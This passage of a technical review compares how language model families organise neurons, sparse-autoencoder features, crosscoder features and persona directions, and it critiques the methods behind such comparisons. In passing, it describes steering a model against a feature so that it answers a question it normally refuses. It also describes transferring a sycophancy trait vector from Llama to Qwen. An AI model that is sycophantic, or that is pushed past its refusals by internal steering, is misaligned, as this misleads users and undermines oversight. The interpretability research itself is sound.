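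Llama 3 splits the order number 4096 into the tokens "409" and "6", while Qwen splits it into four single digits. The procedure joins Qwen's digits one at a time until they match Llama's "409". It then pairs Llama's activation at "409" with Qwen's at "9", and pairs the two models' activations at "6". It leaves out Qwen's activations at "4" and "0", so it can't match a Qwen neuron that is active only at the start of a number.

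The alignment between Llama and Qwen worked for 992 of 1,000 texts. Seven of the eight failures were chats, and common causes were curly quotation marks, arrows and other unusual characters. After a failure, the procedure discards the rest of the text. Agent transcripts are long and full of code and special characters, so they may fail more often. The procedure also skips special tokens, which removes many of the markers in a chat template.

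Role-conditioned neurons are even harder to match, because the same agent or persona produces different text in different models. To correlate activations, researchers would have to give both models the same finished transcript, which at least one of the models would not have written.

### Matching features from separate autoencoders

Since so few single neurons match, some researchers compare learned features instead. A sparse autoencoder takes the residual stream x at one token and calculates

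h = g(W x + b)

x̂ = W′ h

where x̂ is an approximation of x. The list h has thousands of entries, and training pushes most of them to zero at any given token. Each entry is a feature, and the matching column of W′, its decoder vector, is the direction that the feature adds to the approximation.

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, compared sparse autoencoders trained separately on different models. They paired each feature with the most strongly correlated feature in the other model, which required both models to use the same tokenizer. They then used two measures to test whether the paired features' decoder vectors are arranged similarly in the two models. SVCCA finds weighted sums of each model's coordinates that correlate as strongly as possible across the paired features, and averages those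 correlations. RSA checks whether features that are close together in one model are also close together in the other.

Between layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. The RSA score was 0.195, compared with about 0.0004 for random pairings. The two sets of features are therefore similar up to a linear transformation, but the distances between features in one model agree only weakly with those in the other.

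These scores typically cover only about 20% of the feature pairs. Lan and colleagues removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs whose most activating words had nothing in common, and cases where several features shared one partner. Random pairings of the remaining features scored far lower, so the filter didn't create the similarity, but we can infer little from them about the other 80%.

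In a comparison of Gemma-1-2B with Gemma-2-2B, a group of 36 feature pairs labeled "People/Roles" had an SVCCA score of 0.66, compared with 0.15 when the researchers shuffled the pairs. They selected this group by the words that activate the features most. A feature that responds to the word "doctor" in a text may play no part in making a model answer as a doctor, so the score isn't evidence that personas match.

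The autoencoders are also unreliable. When Lan and colleagues trained two on the same Pythia-70M model from different seeds, the average SVCCA score between matching layers was only 0.376. They trained these on 100 million tokens, compared with 8.2 billion for the public autoencoders they used elsewhere. Two autoencoders for a one-layer model trained on simple stories scored 0.94. A feature may therefore lack a match in another model because of the autoencoder rather than the model.

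### How crosscoders create false differences

A crosscoder avoids the need to match features afterwards, because researchers train it on both models at once. At each token it calculates one set of feature activations, f, from the two residual streams, and uses them to approximate both:

x̂_A = Σ f_j d_j,A + b_A

x̂_B = Σ f_j d_j,B + b_B

Each feature j has one decoder vector for each model, d_j,A and d_j,B. If both are long, the models share the feature. If d_j,B has zero length, the feature appears to exist only in model A.

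A feature that looks unique to one model may actually be shared by both. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and found two ways in which the original training method, which uses an L1 penalty on the lengths of the decoder vectors, makes shared features look unique to the chat model.

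The first is shrinkage. Suppose a feature has a strength of 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model. When it is fully active, training chooses each decoder length d to minimise

(strength − d)² + 0.6 d

where 0.6 is an invented weight for the penalty. The best length is the strength minus 0.3, which gives 0.7 for the chat model and exactly zero for the base model. A feature that the base model has at almost a third of the strength looks entirely new.

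The penalty also allows one concept to split into two features. A shared feature with a length of 1 in both models adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. Two separate features, each with a length of 1 in one model and zero in the other, also add 2 if they are active on the same tokens, so the penalty does not favor the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found such pairs in practice. One feature was assigned to the chat model and the other to the base model, and their decoder vectors pointed in the same direction.

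To detect these errors, they multiply the contribution of a feature that supposedly belongs only to the chat model by a number β, chosen to best fit the base model's activations. They do the same for the chat model and divide the first β by the second. In the shrinkage example, the values are 0.3/0.7 and 1/0.7, so their ratio is 0.3, the feature's true relative strength. A ratio near zero would suggest that the feature is specific to the chat model. In a version of this test that checks for the two errors separately, most of the 3,176 features that the L1 crosscoder had assigned to the chat model were not specific to it.

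Training with BatchTopK instead largely fixed the problem. This method keeps only the most active features in each batch of text and does not penalize decoder length. Most of the features it assigned to the chat model passed the test. Minder and colleagues also added features to the base model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. Over nine early response tokens, adding the half of the features that looked most chat-specific closed 50% of the gap between the two models' predictions, measured by KL divergence, compared with 6% for the other half.

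About 40% of these chat features were active mainly on chat template tokens. A comparison between model families that skips special tokens could miss such features. This matters for personas because a model often has to use the template to tell an instruction from ordinary text.

### Llama compared with Qwen

Minder and colleagues used crosscoders to compare two models from one lineage. Jiralerspong and Bricken were the first to use them to compare models with different architectures. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a version of Qwen3-8B that DeepSeek had trained further. They used a crosscoder with 131,072 features and 100 million aligned pairs of activations from the residual stream in a middle layer.

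An ordinary crosscoder found no features that belonged strictly to one model. Among the 500 features most biased towards Llama, the Llama decoder vector was typically about eight times as long as the Qwen one, but the Qwen vector was never zero. The researchers therefore designed a version that reserves 5% of the features for each model, sets the other model's decoder vectors to zero for those features, and shares the remaining 90%.

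This makes differences easier to find, but a decoder length of zero is no longer evidence of a difference, because the design guarantees it. The crosscoder reserves 6,554 features for Llama regardless of how many real differences there are. In a simulation with known concepts, the new design found more true differences than an ordinary crosscoder, but it usually also wrongly assigned more features to a single model. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most of the exclusive features in the real models don't correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour, and they recommend using the method for screening, followed by further tests.

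Their main test translates a feature's decoder vector with a separate linear map from one model's activations to the other's. They then steer both models and have another language model rate how similar the effects are. If the effects are completely different, the feature gets the highest exclusivity score, 5. The test is useful because it doesn't depend on the crosscoder, but a map that fits typical activations well could still translate a rare feature badly.

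Some of the features passed stronger tests. One feature in Qwen controls how closely it follows the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. Steering against it made Qwen answer a question about Tiananmen Square that it normally refuses, while steering with it produced propaganda. When translated to Llama, the feature had almost no effect. A feature for American exceptionalism worked in Llama but not in Qwen. The Communist Party feature appeared in all five training runs and the American exceptionalism feature in four, while narrower political features appeared in only two or three. Jiralerspong and Bricken point out that these results concern how a model represents a concept. Llama may know the Chinese government's positions without having one direction that makes it adopt them.

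### Whether anyone has matched role-conditioned neurons

None of these five studies matches role-conditioned neurons one to one across model families. Gurnee and colleagues and Nandan and colleagues matched MLP neurons, but they compared only models with the same architecture and did not select neurons by role. Lan and colleagues and Jiralerspong and Bricken matched features of the residual stream.

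The closest result comes from Jiralerspong and Bricken, who translated three character-trait vectors from Llama to Qwen. The vectors make Llama evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination. For each one, they found the shared features whose Llama decoder vectors were closest to it in direction, then averaged those features' Qwen decoder vectors, giving more weight to closer matches. Steering Qwen with the translated sycophancy vector produced responses much like Llama's. No single feature closely matched any of the three vectors (the highest cosine similarity was 0.38), so the transfer depended on a combination of features. This suggests that at least one trait corresponds to related directions in the two model families, but it doesn't identify neurons in either.

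Correlation matching could be extended to role-conditioned neurons, but correlating activations over a whole transcript would be misleading. Suppose tool calls make up 20% of a transcript, and two neurons have zero activation everywhere else. Within the calls, each has a mean activation of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, but their variations are unrelated. Their correlation over the whole transcript is still 0.93 because both switch on during tool calls, though one might respond to brackets and the other to tool names. Measuring the correlation only within the calls would give zero and reveal the false match.

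Neurons in two models may also not match one to one. Gurnee and colleagues found 105 neurons in their GPT-2 model that respond to the start of a text, and several near-duplicate neurons for some individual words. If Llama has 20 interchangeable neurons for tool calls and Qwen has 50, any one-to-one pairing would be partly arbitrary and would leave at least 30 of Qwen's neurons unmatched, even if the two groups have the same function.

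## Comparing how neurons are organised when they cannot be matched

Researchers can compare two models without pairing their neurons. Within each model, they measure how much the neurons for each role overlap with the neurons for every other role. This gives a table with one entry per pair of roles. The tables have the same rows and columns however different the models are, so researchers can compare them directly. This is a second-order comparison, because it compares relations between sets of neurons instead of the neurons themselves. RSA, one of the two measures that Lan and colleagues used for features, works the same way.

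### An example with three roles

Suppose model A has 1,000 MLP neurons and model B has 3,000. Both work as agents, and a researcher selects the top 10% of each model's neurons for each of three roles: the plan, the tool call and the final answer. That makes 100 neurons per role in A and 300 in B.

| Pair of roles | Shared in A | Overlap in A | Shared in B | Overlap in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call and final answer | 40 | 40/160 = 0.25 | 150 | 150/450 = 0.33 |
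| Tool call and plan | 20 | 20/180 = 0.11 | 75 | 75/525 = 0.14 |
| Final answer and plan | 10 | 10/190 = 0.05 | 40 | 40/560 = 0.07 |

The overlaps are all higher in B, but their order is the same in both models. Kendall's tau measures this kind of agreement. It takes every pair of entries and checks whether the two tables rank them the same way:

τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked in opposite ways) / all pairs

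Three entries make three pairs, and both tables order each pair the same way, so τ is 1. If B's first two overlaps were swapped, the tables would order one pair differently, and τ would be (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. Unrelated tables have a τ of about zero.

Renumbering B's neurons would not change its table, and the models' different widths don't matter either. But three roles are too few for a real test. Their three entries have only six possible orders, so two unrelated models would agree perfectly one time in six. A table for 46 tasks, by comparison, has 1,035 entries.

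### Attribution patching

Han and colleagues made this comparison for 46 tasks and six models. To score how much each MLP neuron matters to a task, they used attribution patching, which works on pairs of inputs with different correct answers. After "The keys on the table", the verb should be "are", and after "The key on the table", it should be "is". Let m be the model's preference for "are" over "is", the difference between the scores it gives the two words. A neuron's attribution is

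attribution = (a_original − a_alternative) × ∂m/∂a

The first factor is the difference between the neuron's activations on the two inputs, both taken at the last token of the prompt. The second factor is the gradient, the rate at which m changes for small changes in the activation. Their product estimates how much of the preference the model would lose if the neuron's activation were replaced with its activation on the other input.

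Suppose a neuron's activation is 2.0 after "keys" and 0.5 after "key", and the gradient is 0.3. Its attribution is 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.45. Another neuron's activation is 5.0 after "keys" and 1.0 after "key", but its gradient is only 0.01, so its attribution is 4.0 × 0.01 = 0.04. The second neuron's activation differs more between plural and singular, but the choice of verb hardly depends on it.

Measuring these effects directly would take a separate run of the model for every neuron, or more than a million runs per pair of inputs. Attribution patching needs only one run on each input and one gradient calculation, but it relies on m changing linearly with the activation, which is only roughly true.

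The arbitrary scale and sign of neurons in gated MLPs don't affect attribution. Rescaling a neuron multiplies its activation difference by some factor and divides its gradient by the same factor, so their product, the attribution, stays the same.

### Neuron overlap in 46 tasks

Han and colleagues grouped their tasks into four domains: 8 in language, 20 in formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), 9 in physical reasoning and 9 in social reasoning. The domains follow networks that neuroscientists have found in the human brain, although many of these tasks have never been tested in a brain scanner.

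They used only pairs of inputs that the model answered correctly both times, and only tasks where this held for at least 60% of pairs. For each task, they selected the neurons with the highest positive attributions, up to 0.1% of all MLP neurons in the model, or between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons.

The six models come from four families. The table gives the average Jaccard overlap, in per cent, for pairs of tasks from the same domain and for pairs from different domains.

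| Model | Developer | MLP neurons | Same domain | Different domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | Mistral AI | 1.31 million | 11.1 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Alibaba | 1.77 million | 12.4 | 2.6 |
| OLMo-2-32B | Allen Institute for AI | 1.77 million | 13.9 | 2.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Meta | 2.29 million | 11.7 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Alibaba | 2.37 million | 14.2 | 3.5 |
| Mistral-Large-123B | Mistral AI | 2.52 million | 12.5 | 2.9 |

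The overlap averages 12.9% for pairs of tasks within a domain and 3.0% for pairs across domains. This means that two tasks from the same domain share about 23% of their selected neurons, and two from different domains share about 6%. Random selections of this size would overlap by only 0.05%. The modularity in the paper's title is therefore a matter of degree, since tasks from different domains still share far more neurons than expected by chance.

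The difference also depends on counting only the top neurons. With the top 5% instead of the top 0.1%, the overlap is 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them. The four domains mostly use different neurons in the same middle and late layers. Only language tasks also have many of their neurons in the early layers.

### Ablating one task's neurons during another

Han and colleagues tested whether the shared neurons matter by selecting neurons on one task and ablating them while the model worked on another. They replaced each selected neuron's activation with its value on the second task's alternative input. For example, they could select neurons on addition, then run a multiplication problem with those neurons set to their activations from a slightly different multiplication problem.

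Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on average when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 when they didn't. The next table gives the results for each domain. The last column is the average drop in that domain's accuracy after ablating neurons from the other domains.

| Domain | Own neurons, own domain | Own neurons, other domains | Other neurons, own domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
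| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

These results meet the specificity condition much better than most persona studies do, because the control neurons matter for other, similar tasks. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the differences are in the same direction but not statistically significant (p = 0.074 and 0.146), so the evidence for separate social neurons comes mainly from overlap.

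Formal reasoning also has a large influence on the average drop of 25.9 points, because its 20 tasks make up 380 of the 580 within-domain pairs of source and target tasks. Giving the four domains equal weight lowers the average drop to about 19 points.

The size of the drop depends on the method too. Swapping in activations from the alternative input removes the neurons' original information and adds information about the wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, this lowered accuracy by 32.9 points in formal reasoning and 14.9 in physical reasoning. Replacing the same neurons' activations with their averages lowered it by only 8.0 and 1.8 points. Accuracy fell more in formal reasoning with both methods, but the smaller drops with averaging show that the model can do most of these tasks without the information in the selected neurons.

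### How closely the six models agree

Each model has a table of overlaps between tasks. Across the 15 possible pairs of models, Kendall's τ between these tables averaged 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.06. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.70 means that 85% of the pairs of entries are in the same order in both tables. The tables of ablation effects agreed less, with an average τ of 0.59.

The division of the tasks into four domains explains part of this agreement. If every within-domain overlap were higher than every cross-domain overlap in both models, and the order were otherwise random, τ would be about 0.40 for these 46 tasks. The models therefore also share finer structure, such as which kinds of reasoning task have the most neurons in common.

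Similarity within families can't explain the result either. Only two of the 15 pairs contain models from the same family (one Mistral pair and one Qwen pair). Even if the models in both of those pairs agreed perfectly, the other 13 pairs would have to average at least 0.65.

It is harder to say how much the models differ, because Han and colleagues do not report how well two tables from the same model agree when different test items produce them. If that agreement were 0.75, a τ of 0.70 between models would be nearly as high as possible, whereas if it were 0.95, the models would differ noticeably.

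### GPT-2 and shared vocabulary

The tables could also agree because of the tasks' wording. Physical questions contain words for objects and materials, and social ones contain words for people and feelings. A model that responded only to these words might show the same grouping without reasoning.

Han and colleagues tested this with GPT-2 Small. The model got both inputs of a pair right in 77% of language cases, but in only 3% of formal reasoning cases, 5% of physical reasoning cases and 9% of social reasoning cases. Random answers would get both right 25% of the time. GPT-2 does worse than that on the reasoning cases because it tends to prefer the same answer for both inputs.

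In GPT-2, overlap within domains was still 2.67 times as high as overlap between domains, mostly because of the language tasks. Without those tasks, the ratio fell to 1.57 (p = 0.05). The wording of the reasoning tasks alone therefore does not produce a clear grouping in every model. The paper describes the effect in GPT-2 as an order of magnitude weaker than in the large models, but the effect sizes it reports (0.37 against at least 0.68) differ only by a factor of about two.

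GPT-2 is an imperfect baseline, however. Attribution patching is used to find neurons that make the model change its answer between two inputs, and GPT-2 rarely changes its answer, so its scores on the reasoning tasks could be mostly noise. If they are, the test provides little evidence about whether a large model groups tasks by computation or by vocabulary.

In a second control, aimed directly at vocabulary, the researchers sorted the tasks into four clusters with each of four measures of prompt similarity. They compared the clusters with the four domains using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a match no better than chance.

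| Basis for the clusters | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|
| Neuron overlap | 0.78 |
| Sentence embeddings (SBERT) | 0.39 |
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.36 |
| Shared words (TF-IDF) | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-32B's own token embeddings | 0.04 |

They also used regression to check whether two tasks from the same domain share more neurons than the similarity of their prompts predicts. Such tasks do share more, with all four measures of similarity. But the effect of belonging to the same domain is only 0.14 standard deviations when similarity is measured with sentence embeddings, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 with the other three measures. Much of the domain structure is therefore also present in the sentence-level meaning of the prompts.

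All four measures use the prompts but not the answers. Since the researchers measured attribution at the last token before the answer, the selected neurons could include many that simply raise the probability of certain words. Addition and multiplication would then share neurons because the answers to both are numbers. This can't be the whole explanation, because arithmetic problems in words and in symbols also share neurons, although their answers look different. Testing tasks from different domains that all require "yes" or "no" would show how much of the sharing comes from similar answers.

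### Comparing personas in three model families

The same approach works for personas. The two main studies use directions in the residual stream, so they compare how models arrange roles but don't identify neurons.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 characters, such as a gamer, an oracle and a hive. Each character answered 240 questions under five different system prompts. The researchers dropped responses in which the model didn't take on the role, then averaged the residual stream in a middle layer over the tokens of the remaining ones. This gave a vector for each role. (Some characters have two, because the researchers treated full and partial role-playing separately.)

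They then ran PCA on each model's role vectors. The first component of Llama's vectors is a direction among 8,192 coordinates and can't be compared with a direction in Qwen. But within each model, they could take the cosine similarity between each role's vector and the first component, which gives a list with one number per role. They then correlated these lists between models.

| Component | Qwen and Llama | Gemma and the other two |
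|---|---|---|
| First | Above 0.92 | Above 0.92 |
| Second | 0.89 | Below 0.61 |
| Third | 0.56 | Near zero |

In all three models, the first component has characters such as bards and tricksters at one end and evaluators and analysts at the other. The models' default Assistant persona lies close to the evaluators and analysts. Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average over the roles. Steering the models away from the Assistant made them more willing to adopt another identity completely.

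In Qwen and Llama, the second component goes from collective beings, such as a swarm, to individuals, such as a teenager. In Gemma, it goes from informal to systematic roles. Comparing only the first component would make the three families look more alike than they are.

The axis may partly reflect the text rather than the persona that produced it. A bard's answers differ in style from an analyst's, and the role vectors are averages over those answers. When the researchers ran the Gemma model's responses through its base version, the first component was nearly the same as in the original model (cosine 0.93). They take this as evidence that the axis already exists after pretraining. The similarity could also arise if the axis distinguishes theatrical from professional prose.

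### A scale from individuals to institutions

Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Axis*, looked for a more specific pattern. They wrote 75 roles at five levels of social scale, from individuals to nations and international bodies, and had each model answer the 240 questions Lu and colleagues used. The granularity axis is the average vector of the two highest levels minus the average of the two lowest. They first examined Qwen3-8B, then repeated the procedure in Llama-3.1-8B.

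A role's projection measures how far its vector extends along the axis. The "rescaled" columns below show the published averages on a scale where the lowest level is 0 and the highest is 1.

| Level | Example | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen, rescaled | Llama, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Worried parent | 0.5 | −0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Community organizer | 11.1 | 1.2 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| 3 | Hospital administrator | 17.3 | 2.1 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
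| 4 | Central bank governor | 22.6 | 3.2 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 5 | World Bank president | 23.3 | 3.3 | 1 | 1 |

The raw range is more than five times as large in Qwen, but the two models' activations have different units. After rescaling, the spacing of the levels is almost the same. The levels also have the same order in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, where Qin and colleagues chose the layer in advance by its relative depth.

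Some of this order is built into the method. Levels 1, 2, 4 and 5 define the axis, so the upper two will score higher on average than the lower two whatever the model represents. Across the 75 roles, the rank correlation between level and projection is about 0.95 in both 8B models. But randomly shuffling the levels and rebuilding the axis gave a correlation at least as high in 13% of cases for Qwen and 7% for Llama. With thousands of coordinates and only 75 roles, the difference between two group averages separates almost any two groups.

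Level 3 is a better test because it is not used in the definition. It lies between the lower and upper levels in both models, and shuffling rarely put it so clearly between them (p = 0.02 and 0.005). The gap between levels 4 and 5 is no larger than would be expected by chance.

Qin and colleagues also controlled for style by giving the model the same finished text after every role prompt, so that only the role differed. The roles kept nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.93 in Qwen and 0.96 in Llama, so the axis doesn't just reflect the wording of the answers. The role prompts still differ, though, and often state the scale outright, for instance that a neighbourhood leader thinks about a few hundred households.

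Two models can arrange roles in the same way and still respond differently to the same kind of intervention. Steering along the axis worked in both models, but it had a larger effect in Llama. On 12 questions that invite a personal answer, it raised the social scale of the responses from 2.0 to 3.2 out of 5 in Llama and from 2.2 to 2.7 in Qwen. On a broader set of policy questions, steering Llama in the opposite direction made 42.5% of its responses repetitive or incoherent.

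The granularity axis is also the largest component of the role vectors in this study, with a cosine of 0.96 or more in both 8B models. In the work by Lu and colleagues, the largest component is similarity to the Assistant. These two axes point in different directions, with a cosine of only 0.23 in Qwen3-8B and 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B. The difference probably comes from the choice of roles. The roles in this study were chosen to run from parents to presidents, so they vary most in social scale, while the roles used by Lu and colleagues include ghosts and auditors and vary most in how much they resemble an assistant. The largest component therefore depends on the researchers' list of roles as well as on the model.

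### A claim about thirty models

*Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models* (Nordfors, 2026) makes the broadest claim about a common organisation. Nordfors studied MLP neurons in 30 models from eleven families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and reports the same layered arrangement in all of them. Neurons for particular languages, such as English or Chinese, are most prominent in the outer layers, neurons for topics come next, and neurons for "archetypes", abstract patterns that occur in many fields, such as a tipping point, are in the middle. In the Gemma 4 models, the arrangement appears only in the first layers, which Nordfors suggests is because these models also process images and audio.

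This evidence is much weaker than that of Han and colleagues, because the paper does not describe how he built the neuron maps. Readers can't check how he decided that a neuron belongs to an archetype rather than a topic, or whether the same procedure would produce layers from meaningless labels. He also scaled each of the three categories to its own strongest neurons, so the maps show where each category is strongest but not which category is strongest in a given layer.

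The paper also includes an ablation test in one model, Qwen3.8-27B. Zeroing the neurons for "the tipping point" made the model name a different pattern for a text about a collapsing ecosystem, while it still recognised the topic as ecology. Zeroing the same number of random neurons changed neither answer. But each set has 40,000 to 53,000 neurons, about 4% of the model's total, and the random sets match it in number per layer, not in activity. Nordfors also acknowledges that the model lost the pattern on most texts but kept the topic less often, and that he chose to publish examples where it kept the topic.

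Nordfors makes a second-order comparison, claiming from experiments with sixteen models that archetypes which are close together in one model are close together in the others. The paper gives no correlations or other data for this claim. He has released the neuron sets and the code for the ablation test, so others can repeat that test.

Some independent results are consistent with parts of this account. Earlier studies found neurons for individual languages in the first and last layers, and the language tasks of Han and colleagues rely partly on early layers. However, those tasks test English grammar and word meaning, not the ability to distinguish English from Chinese.

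### What agreement between tables leaves open

Two models can have the same table although their neurons do different things. In the example with three roles, the 40 neurons that model A shares between tool calls and final answers might respond to brackets, and the 150 in model B to file names. The overlaps would not change. A high τ shows that two models group tasks in the same way, but further tests would be needed to show that they solve them in the same way.

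The models are also not independent, because their training texts probably overlap heavily. In ordinary writing, sums and feelings rarely appear in the same passage, so any model trained on it may learn to process them with different neurons. This would explain why Llama and Qwen agree, but it would make the six models closer to repeated observations of one body of text than to six separate confirmations. Han and colleagues suggest that modularity may be a general property of intelligent systems, because it appears both in brains and in language models. Distinguishing that explanation from the influence of the training text would require training similar models on texts that mix the domains differently.

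Every model in these studies also saw the same test items. Seven of the nine physical tasks and three of the nine social ones use a template with two solved examples before the question. Neurons that respond to this template could raise the overlap between those tasks in every model, which would make the tables agree. The persona studies have the same problem, since each used the same role descriptions and questions for all its models.

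Researchers could reduce this problem by having different people write two sets of items for the same tasks, then using one set for Llama and the other for Qwen. They would also need to measure τ between the two sets within Llama alone. If the agreement between the models were about as high as the agreement within Llama, neither the templates nor the wording could explain it.

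## What a difference in role neurons shows about two models

Suppose a researcher selects tool-call neurons in two models and finds 400 in model A and 1,200 in model B. It is tempting to conclude that B uses more neurons for tool calls. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The researcher ran the same procedure on both models.
2. The procedure measures the same property in both.
3. It selects equally well in both.
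4. Both models use the selected neurons to produce the behaviour.

If all four conditions hold, a difference in the neurons' number, depth or effect is a difference between the models. Otherwise, it may come from the measurement.

### How the premises can fail

Two procedures for identifying neurons can differ without anyone noticing. For example, the circuit-finding toolkit described in *CircuitKIT* (2026) defines "MLP neurons" by default as the entries that an MLP block writes to the residual stream. Users have to change a setting to score hidden units instead.

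The scoring method also affects which components are selected. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* applied two attribution methods to the same tasks in five models. For a single task, the MLP neurons selected by the two methods had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.16, and the attention heads and whole MLP blocks had an overlap of 0.23. With one of the methods, the heads and blocks selected for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56, so changing the method changed the selection of heads and blocks more than changing the task did. A difference between two model families is more credible if it appears with both methods.

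Huang and colleagues' results depended heavily on where the persona appeared in the prompt. Researchers who placed it differently for Llama and Gemma could therefore mistake the effect of placement for a difference between the models, even if they identified role neurons the same way in both. Running several prompt templates on each model would show whether results differ more between models than between templates.

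Comparing neuron counts between models also requires knowing how many neurons each model has. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compares Llama 3 8B, which has about 458,000 neurons, with Gemma 3 4B, which has about 348,000. A set of 1,000 neurons would be 0.22% of the Llama model's total and 0.29% of the Gemma model's.

A procedure can also work better in one model than in the other. Suppose A and B each have 200 neurons that matter for a task, but B answers fewer of the test questions correctly, so its attribution scores are noisier. The procedure might find 180 of the neurons in A and 90 in B, making B appear to have half as many. Researchers can guard against this by using only questions that both models answer correctly, and by checking how well the results from two halves of the data agree in each model.

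Researchers comparing two models can also vary the threshold for selecting neurons. When Han and colleagues widened their cut-off from the top 0.05% of neurons to the top 5%, the ratio of within-domain to cross-domain overlap fell from 5.4 to 1.4. A difference in cut-off alone could therefore produce a gap this large between two models. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025), the number of selected neurons changed with the threshold, but at every threshold tested, more neurons served both a model's default values and its prompted ones than served only one of the two. A pattern that holds across thresholds is a better basis for comparing models than a neuron count.

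The threshold for passing a test can cause a similar problem. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a steering test that eighteen layers of a Gemma model passed and no layer of a Llama model did. The paper warns that requiring an effect to be several times larger than its control is unreliable when the control is close to zero. A fivefold test would pass an effect of 0.01 with a control of 0.001 but fail an effect of 0.8 with a control of 0.2. Such a test should also require a minimum effect size.

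The control may be unreliable. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), a study of attention heads, the random control for Pythia-1B gave 36% with the original seed but averaged 8% over eight other seeds.

### Equal doses and equal effects

Researchers usually test whether two models use the selected units by intervening on those units in both. An intervention of the same absolute size can have a strong effect in one model and a negligible effect in the other. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) steered models along the differences between their representations of medical topics. These differences had a median length of 18.1 in Qwen3-8B-Base and 666.6 in Gemma-3-4B-it. An intervention large enough to steer the Qwen model changed 13 of Gemma's 1,624 answers, and a random vector changed 12. An intervention scaled to Gemma's own activations changed 118. The first result alone would have looked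 like evidence that Gemma doesn't use these directions.

*Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025) found the same problem in four model families. Choosing a separate steering strength for each model recovered 93–99% of the best effect a full search could find.

Scaling the dose to the residual stream helps, but equal relative doses can still have unequal effects. Researchers could instead raise the dose in each model until behaviour changes by the same amount, for example until abstention falls by ten points. They could then compare how many neurons this takes and how much else changes. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) does part of this by finding the permitted dose that changes each model's behaviour most and reporting its relative size.

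How much models appear to differ also depends on the causal test. The *CircuitKIT* paper used one selection procedure to find circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks in six models from different families, then tested the circuits in two ways. On both tests, a score of 1 means the circuit fully reproduces the model's behaviour. Every circuit scored at least 0.91 when the rest of the model received activations from an alternative input, but scores ranged from 0.24 in Gemma-2-2B to 1.00 in Phi-2 when the rest was set to zero.

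### Comparing numbers in six models

In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, an ACL student research workshop paper, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) searched six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters for the circuit that answers questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:". Every model got at least 98% of 1,000 random questions right, so a model that seems to lack the circuit can still answer the questions.

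The main units in the study are attention heads. The researchers ran each model on a question whose answer is "Yes" and on the same question with the numbers swapped. They then copied one head's output from the first run into the second and calculated

score = (m after copying − m swapped) / (m original − m swapped)

where m is the model's preference for "Yes" over "No". If m is 3 for the original question, −3 for the swapped one and −0.8 after copying, the head's score is 2.2/6, or 0.37.

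| Model | Accuracy (%) | Layer of top head | Highest score | Second-highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 99.8 | 17 of 28 | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99.8 | 24 of 36 | 0.371 | 0.204 |
| Qwen3-4B | 99.7 | 22 of 36 | 0.332 | 0.168 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.7 | 18 of 28 | 0.217 | 0.126 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 98.1 | 15 of 32 | 0.232 | 0.090 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 99.8 | 25 of 42 | 0.083 | 0.070 |

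Bhardia and colleagues also applied PCA to the residual stream before and after the top head's layer. In the Qwen models, the "Yes" and "No" questions overlap before that layer and separate after it, which suggests the heads there produce the answer. In Llama and Gemma, the questions separate earlier, from about layer 13 in Llama and partly from layer 18 in Gemma, so the top heads seem to strengthen an answer that is already present.

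The researchers traced the circuit further in Qwen2.5-3B and found that a head in layer 20 feeds both of the top heads in layer 24. One of these top heads contributes most to an MLP neuron in layer 30 that promotes "Yes", and the other to an MLP neuron in layer 31 that promotes "No". The researchers also found a similar but less sharply divided arrangement in Qwen3-1.7B.

They conclude that Qwen models share a localised circuit, while Llama and Gemma spread the computation over many heads.

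### How well the conclusion holds

There is reasonably good evidence that the answer appears earlier in Llama and Gemma. If early separation were unrelated to model family, the chance that the two models showing it are the two non-Qwen models would be 1 in 15, which is suggestive for such a small sample.

The claim that the computation is spread over many heads fits Gemma but not Llama. Llama's top head scores 2.6 times as high as its second, a larger ratio than in any of the Qwen models.

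The researchers traced connections and searched for MLP neurons only in the Qwen models, because they judged that no heads stood out in Llama and Gemma. The study therefore can't show whether Llama or Gemma has MLP neurons like the ones in Qwen2.5-3B.

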